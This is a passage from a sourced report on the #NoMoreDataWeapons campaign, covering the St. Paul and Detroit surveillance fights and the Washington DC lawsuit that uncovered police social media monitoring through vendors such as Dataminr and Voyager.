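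Milner told Hopkinson that D4BL organized a forum and a small conference in St. Paul, with introductory classes on data science and algorithms, and was there as the residents developed their strategy. She said D4BL also provided money, research, insurance and fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives donations for a group that is not one. She described this as supporting local people. Ashoka's profile gives D4BL a larger role, crediting the thousands of people in its network with "challenging and overturning" the plan.

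The two *Star Tribune* articles, the coalition's statement and Pfefferkorn's account don't mention D4BL. D4BL may still have been involved, since local reporters may well leave out an organization that only ran training. The Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder (2020) lists D4BL among the national partners of the Twin Cities Innovation Alliance, which Pfefferkorn co-founded. This documents the relationship, but Milner is the only source for how much D4BL contributed. Other groups also claim a leading role. In the Bush Foundation's *Oyate Hotanin*, the local organization of that name says it led an effort to dissolve the agreement, using its seat on a county juvenile justice body to reach city and county leaders.

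Milner also said the coalition pushed for a new plan to address the community's longstanding demands, but she did not say whether it got one. When the officials dissolved the agreement, they promised public meetings and a "new framework", and they still wanted their agencies to work together. Residents told the *Star Tribune* they doubted anyone would listen to them.

### Detroit: opposing a system already in use

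Opponents in Detroit faced an existing camera program, Project Green Light, which the Detroit hub described in a post that Data for Black Lives published in March 2021, a week after the campaign's launch. The police started the program in 2016 with an alarm company, Comcast and local businesses. A business pays to join, puts up a flashing green light and gets top priority when it calls the police. The program began with eight or nine gas stations and grew to more than 2,000 cameras at over 700 sites, including public housing, schools and medical facilities. In 2019 residents learned that police had been using facial recognition with the program since 2017.

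Residents and local groups spent more than a year asking the city council and the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian oversight body, to ban the software. The council instead approved another $220,000 to extend the contract. Opponents won some limits in 2019, which the hub credits to public pressure. Police agreed not to run facial recognition on live video, to report on its use to the board every week, and to notify city leaders of any misuse within 24 hours. According to the hub, the weekly reports showed that police used the software on Black people "100% of the time", but the hub doesn't give the number of searches.

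In early 2020 the organizers turned to an elected commission that was rewriting the city charter, Detroit's equivalent of a constitution. That year they began talks with council members Raquel Castañeda-López and Mary Sheffield, prompted partly by the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Michael Oliver after mistaken facial recognition matches and by the protests over George Floyd's murder. The talks produced the Detroiters' Bill of Rights, a set of proposals on water, housing, disability, immigration, recreation and safety.

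The safety proposals would have restricted facial recognition, required the council to pass an ordinance on future surveillance technology, and kept former police officers off the oversight board. Organizers met three or four times a week for most of a year, and the commission adopted many of their proposals in some form. The hub wrote that passing the charter would be "effectively saying #NoMoreDataWeapons". It named 16 partner organizations in the coalition and did not claim to have led it.

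The charter, which went to voters as Proposal P, covered far more than surveillance. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan (2021), a nonpartisan policy group, explained that it would create new departments and commissions and shift power between the mayor and the council. The mayor's side argued that the city could not afford it. CBS News (2021) reported that Governor Gretchen Whitmer had declined to support the charter and that lower courts had ruled to keep it off the ballot, but the Michigan Supreme Court overruled them the week before the vote.

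On 3 August 2021, Detroiters rejected Proposal P, a proposed new city charter, by 46,707 votes to 22,696 (67% against), according to Michigan Chronicle's *Detroiters Vote Down Proposal P on Tuesday’s Primary Ballot*. WDET's *Detroit Voters Reject Proposal P, Say No to Adopting New City Charter* (2021) lists the mayor, the governor and business groups among the opponents.

The hub reported the loss five days later in Data for Black Lives' *Detroit* (2021), which blames a "relentless and well funded" campaign of billboards, mailers and commercials and says the city's energy company helped pay for it. Several residents had told the author that they no longer wanted to vote. The post gives little weight to the possibility that some voters had read the charter and thought it cost too much. The result also can't show what Detroiters thought of facial recognition, because they had to accept or reject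 the whole document. The hub did not expect another chance to amend the charter until 2034.

In May 2021, before the charter vote, Detroit's city council limited police surveillance through an ordinance sponsored by Sheffield. It requires a public report, a hearing and council approval before the city acquires new surveillance technology. The ordinance does much the same as one of the charter's surveillance provisions would have done, but the hub's post on the charter's defeat does not mention it.

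A lawsuit by Williams led to stricter rules on facial recognition. The ACLU, its Michigan branch and a University of Michigan law clinic represented him. In a June 2024 settlement, the city agreed that police would not arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone, or put a person in a photo lineup without other evidence linking them to the crime. It also agreed to audit earlier cases in which police had used the software to obtain an arrest warrant. The Michigan ACLU was one of the hub's partners, but Williams and his lawyers won the settlement. The settlement still allows police to run facial recognition searches, which D4BL wants to end.

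### Activity since 2024

As of June 2026, D4BL's website lists no campaign activity in 2025 or 2026. The newest items under "data weapons" come from the November 2024 conference. The press coverage the site lists from January 2025 to January 2026 includes articles on credit scores, AI in general, the conference and the treatment of Black creators online, but none with a title about police technology. Local hubs may have done work that D4BL did not post.

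## The Washington, DC lawsuit over police monitoring of social media

The campaign's best-documented action began on 15 December 2020, ten weeks before the campaign launched. D4BL and the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked Washington's Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) for its records on social media monitoring under the District of Columbia's Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Brennan Center (2020) had sent similar requests to the police in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Baltimore in January 2020, but D4BL joined it only in Washington. In the Brennan Center's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, the two groups tied the case to the campaign by describing #NoMoreDataWeapons as part of D4BL's work to "limit police access to technology and data analytics".

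### The missing records

In the Brennan Center's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2020), the groups counted four activities as social media monitoring: following a person, group or hashtag through public posts; using an informant or undercover profile to get into private accounts; running software such as Dataminr; and demanding data from a platform with a subpoena or warrant. They requested 13 categories of records going back to January 2013, including policies, search logs, vendor contracts, audits and MPD's communications with federal agencies about the protests of June 2020. They also asked how many investigations had used social media and how many of those had led to arrests or prosecutions.

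MPD's answer was due on 24 March 2021, after an extension for the pandemic. It released six documents on 30 September, when the groups were threatening to sue, and these contained good evidence that there were more. One, on social media procedures, referred to three others that MPD had not released. MPD said it had found no logs of social media searches, but a 2013 policy that was already public required officers to write weekly reports on what they found. MPD also said it had no records on fictitious accounts, but one of its training documents included the advice to "Change username" if someone blocked an officer. The groups inferred from this that officers had alternative accounts.

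That phrase alone is weak evidence, since an officer could rename an account without having a second one. But the groups were right about undercover accounts. The Brennan Center's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2022), a follow-up, quotes MPD training slides that explain how to use covert accounts and identify an arrest as their "end goal".

The groups filed the Brennan Center's *Freedom of Information Act Appeal* (2021) with the mayor's office on 22 December 2021. The office told MPD to hand over the documents for review but never ruled on the appeal. On 1 March 2022 the groups sued the District in its Superior Court, with the law firm Ballard Spahr representing them for free.

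### What the court ordered and what the District agreed to

The District did not respond to the plaintiffs' first motion for summary judgment, which asked the court to decide the case without a trial. In June 2022 the court put the motion on hold so the two sides could work out what MPD still had to search for. The Brennan Center's *Plaintiffs’ Second Contested Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023) lists ten court orders between then and July 2023 about search terms, searches and late documents. The plaintiffs said that by September 2023 the District had produced most of what they wanted and three disputes remained.

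One was about trade secrets. The District had blacked out nearly all of an agreement for a trial of Voyager, software that maps people's connections online. The plaintiffs replied that the agreement was at least six years old and covered version 3.7 of the software, while the company was advertising version 6.2 by 2020. The District had also released a similar agreement with Dataminr in full.

The District withheld employees' opinions of Dataminr and Sprinklr under an exemption for internal deliberations, which is meant to let officials speak frankly before they settle on a policy. The plaintiffs replied that most of the feedback was factual and that choosing software is not a policy decision. The second argument may have been legally sound, but it fits poorly with the campaign's view that buying a surveillance tool is a decision about how a city polices Black residents.

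The longest dispute was over undercover accounts. In July, August and December 2022, the court ordered MPD to produce records on them. In January 2023 MPD released a registry of the accounts with 13 of its 18 columns blacked out, and withheld every request and approval. The plaintiffs then offered to settle for the names of the platforms and the number and dates of the requests and approvals. The District refused, saying that even this would reveal deliberations, interfere with investigations and expose police techniques. Its objection to naming the platforms is reasonable if MPD uses only one or two, because suspects could move elsewhere, but it is harder to see how a suspect could use the number of approvals.

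The Brennan Center's page on the case links to this motion but not to a ruling on it. MPD released the records under court orders, and the District agreed to pay $400,000 in attorneys' fees, according to MediaLawLetter's *Court Orders D.C. Police to Produce Thousands of Records* (2024). Because the plaintiffs had sued only to obtain records, the court did not have to decide whether the monitoring was legal.

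In all, the plaintiffs obtained over 160,000 documents, totaling almost 750,000 pages. In an April 2024 Truthout article on the results, they say they received 160,000 email alerts from Dataminr, covering 4 June 2020 to 20 May 2022. If each alert counts as one document, nearly all the documents are alerts, and the contracts, policies and internal emails that support most of the findings are a small remainder. The Brennan Center sorts the records into five categories but does not give their sizes.

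### What the vendors claimed and what the police got

Ivey Dyson of the Brennan Center, who later spoke on the campaign's panel in Miami, wrote the *Truthout* article with Milner and Helen Griffiths. They warn that it is "not always clear whether the reality matches the hype". The table below separates the companies' claims from what the records document. Details of the trials come from the plaintiffs' 2023 motion and StateScoop's *Over decade of Washington, D.C., protests, police scanned social media for ‘disrupters’*.

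| Vendor | What it claimed to do | Documented use in Washington | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babel Street | Scan millions of websites and 25 social media platforms in real time | Gave the District's fusion center a list of people at protests in 2015 | Almost $175,000 from 2016 to 2020 |
| Dataminr | Detect threats and major events from social media as they happen | Free trial for 40 users in early 2017; email alerts from 2020 to 2022 | $47,950 for seven annual licenses in 2018; about $200,000 for 50 licenses in 2020 |
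| Sprinklr | Analyze social media data with AI | Tracked terms that MPD chose for the 2017 presidential inauguration | Estimate of $40,000 for a 60-day trial; no proof of payment |
| Voyager | Map people's relationships and predict "extremism" | Trials in 2016 and 2017 | Free trial in 2017, which the company valued at $15,000 |

Other District agencies paid for some of these tools. The fusion center paid for Babel Street and gave MPD access. The District's technology office bought the 50 Dataminr licenses in 2020. Its chief data officer wrote on 29 May, four days after George Floyd's murder, that access "would be very handy" if large protests reached Washington. According to *StateScoop*, 45 of the licenses went to the District's homeland security agency, which runs the fusion center. That left at most five for the police, although the agencies shared information.

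The gap between claim and performance is clearest for Voyager. The company told MPD that its software could search for keywords, list activists and "disrupters", and then explore their networks. An MPD intelligence analyst who reviewed the software in July 2016 found that it took only five Facebook profiles a day, loaded them slowly and gave great weight to mutual friends. It also grouped separate crews together, including some in conflict with each other. The analyst thought that if police knew three members of a five-person robbery group, the software might help them find the other two. The review became public because hackers stole MPD's files in 2021, and the plaintiffs used it as an exhibit in the lawsuit.

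The analyst's complaint is important because police could mistake the software's errors for evidence. If two rivals share enough friends online, a network map may show them as associates, much as a gang member's cousin can end up in New York's gang database under its entry rules.

An MPD employee noted with approval in 2016 that Voyager's software didn't depend on platforms agreeing to share data. In January 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued Voyager. Dyson, Milner and Griffiths write that the company had created 55,000 fake accounts and taken information from about 1.2 million profiles. Meta's case relied heavily on documents that the Brennan Center had obtained from the Los Angeles police through a request that did not involve D4BL.

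### Whom the police watched

The earliest examples concern Black neighborhoods rather than protests. Techdirt's *Public Records Show Cops Are Still Very Interested In Surveilling People* (2024) quotes the Brennan Center's description of MPD reports from May to July 2014 on four areas or groups in overwhelmingly Black wards. The reports drew almost entirely on Twitter and were supposed to cover crime, "beefs" and retaliation, but they also listed a birthday party, a graduation celebration, a cookout and a trip to an amusement park. MPD blacked out most of the text, so readers cannot tell whether officers had reasons for including these events. Still, of all the records, these reports come closest to supporting the campaign's claim that these tools extend the policing of Black people's ordinary lives.

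Some of MPD's protest monitoring was public before the department released most of the records. The Intercept (2022) used internal MPD emails to show that in the fall of 2014 officers in a command center watched activists' accounts, the news and camera feeds while protesters waited to hear whether a grand jury would indict the officer who killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. Emails that the Metropolitan Police Department (2015) released in the lawsuit show that on 29 April 2015, after Freddie Gray's death in Baltimore, a detective sergeant asked for hourly updates on anything found on social media, "until further notice". Staff reported that 367 people had committed to attending a vigil for Rekia Boyd, and they noted how many followers the people sharing a rally announcement had. Most of this is information a department needs to close streets and assign officers, though follower counts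 are less obviously useful for that.

A list from the same year is much harder to explain as traffic planning. Babel Street sent the fusion center the names of people who had been at protests against police brutality in both Ferguson and Baltimore, along with people connected to them who had been in neither place. An analyst at the center passed the list to MPD. Dyson, Milner and Griffiths found a veteran, a student and a public school teacher on it, and could not tell why the company had chosen these people or what the police meant to do with their names. The list shows that officials received information on people because they had protested or knew someone who had, but not that police stopped or arrested anyone as a result.

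Dataminr sent about 220 alerts a day. According to the plaintiffs, the alerts gave the handle, biography and follower count of a person who had posted about a planned protest, along with the post and the location. Some also tracked a march through different users' updates. One included the profile of a recent graduate with fewer than 100 followers. The article doesn't say whether the plaintiffs counted an alert twice when it went to two officers, so the 160,000 alerts may cover fewer separate posts than that.

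During the 2020 protests, the Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) gave lists of upcoming demonstrations to the Secret Service, the National Park Service and the Department of Defense. It also received information from federal agencies. MPD's *Twitter Profiles of Interest For the Protests/Riots* (2024) shows an intelligence lieutenant forwarding profiles that the Secret Service had supplied to several federal agencies, describing them as accounts "reporting on the events" near the White House. The lieutenant added two accounts that were live-streaming, one of which had "news" in its name.

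The agencies did not always agree about who was dangerous. When an MPD lieutenant asked for accounts that were "urging people to riot", a Capitol Police representative listed groups it was tracking, including the local Black Lives Matter chapter, but gave no evidence that they had urged anyone to riot. The Secret Service rejected MPD's warning about a group called All Out DC because none of its posts had incited violence. An MPD officer who flagged one woman's post about a protest then searched her profile and found a photo, supposedly of a child she had left asleep in her car during an earlier protest. *Techdirt* also reports that prosecutors had indicted the head of MPD's intelligence branch, partly for allegedly giving the leader of the Proud Boys information about investigations into the group. The site suspects that he steered the monitoring toward the group's opponents, but the indictment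 alone does not establish that.

### The case for monitoring

Neither MPD nor the technology office responded to *StateScoop*'s questions about the findings, so this account of the police argument relies on MPD's own documents. In its 2013 policy, MPD told officers to search accounts connected with an area after a violent incident there, to help solve the case and spot possible retaliation. A 2015 order required commanders to make sure staff watched social media during major events, to correct false information and use what they could corroborate. The Metropolitan Police Academy's *Social Media*, a training text, warns that criminals use social media for drug trafficking and child sexual exploitation. It also describes a 2013 Facebook post that urged readers to identify a US Park Police officer and shoot him.

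Even *Techdirt*, which is scathing about the police, accepts that they should know about upcoming protests so they can staff them. Some participants in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 discussed it online beforehand, which is an obvious reason for police to watch social media. But it supports looking for plans of violence, whoever makes them, and does little to justify collecting the names of people who have attended two protests.

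The requested numbers of investigations, arrests and prosecutions could have shown what police gained from the monitoring, but Dyson, Milner and Griffiths report none in their article. Without those numbers, nobody can say how often monitoring led police to a crime, or how that compares with the amount of lawful speech police collected.

### Guardrails or elimination

The article ends by arguing that "so long as the police continue to purchase" these tools, departments should adopt "commonsense guardrails" and use the tools in ways that promote public safety without undermining privacy and free speech. This is the usual position of the Brennan Center, which publishes recommended policies for police use of social media. Milner put her name to both the article and the campaign, but Watkins did not ask for guardrails in the campaign's launch post and had called for an end to investment in such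 tools.

The two positions can be compatible if guardrails are a temporary measure. The words "so long as" allow that reading, as does D4BL's account of abolition as a gradual "chipping away." But the article also implies that police could use the tools acceptably, which the campaign denies. The plaintiffs could share a lawsuit because they needed the same records, whatever they wanted to do with them.

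MPD's records give some support to each side. Under the 2013 policy, an officer needed reasonable suspicion and a lieutenant's approval to join a restricted page, but needed no approval to watch public ones. The hourly protest updates of 2015 appear to have complied. *Authority and Purpose*, in the D.C. Municipal Regulations, sets out further rules under a 2004 law for police investigations involving First Amendment activity. D4BL could fairly argue that these rules did not keep protesters' names out of police inboxes. The Brennan Center could answer that the 2013 policy did not restrict the monitoring of public posts, so it did not test strict rules, such as requiring suspicion of a crime before police search for protesters by name.

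### What has changed since

MPD rewrote its policy while the records request was pending. An executive order on using social media for investigations took effect on 15 October 2021, 15 days after MPD told the plaintiffs it had no records on fictitious accounts. A revised version followed on 8 November. The revised order does not mention the request, so the timing alone does not show whether the request prompted the change.

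The November order allows five divisions to use undercover accounts, with a commander's written approval, a central registry and a review of every account every 30 days. These checks are all internal, and none covers ordinary monitoring of public posts, which officers may still do without approval for "any legitimate law enforcement purpose". They may do so under a false identity as long as they don't start a conversation. The order may be looser than the 2013 policy in one respect, because it counts sending a follow request as monitoring. This leaves it unclear whether an officer needs approval to try to follow a private account under a false name.

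The academy was still teaching these rules in a text that was online in September 2025. The Metropolitan Police Department's July 2026 list of general orders leaves out executive orders, so it doesn't show whether the 2021 order remains in force. It does include 2024 orders on drones and a real-time crime center, both on the campaign's list of targets. The lawsuit records document the use of monitoring software only up to 2022, so they don't show what the department pays for now.

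A limited web search found no District law on social media monitoring passed since the lawsuit, though one may exist. The ACLU-D.C. has complained to the D.C. Council for years about "unchecked use of surveillance technology" by MPD and other agencies. In 2026 the Council took up a different issue, the scrutiny of federal officers. The D.C. Council's *Council Increases Scrutiny on Federal Law Enforcement Officers in Force/Death Cases* describes two emergency bills that would rely for this on the presence of MPD officers and the body-worn cameras they must carry, which the campaign counts among its 16 data weapons.
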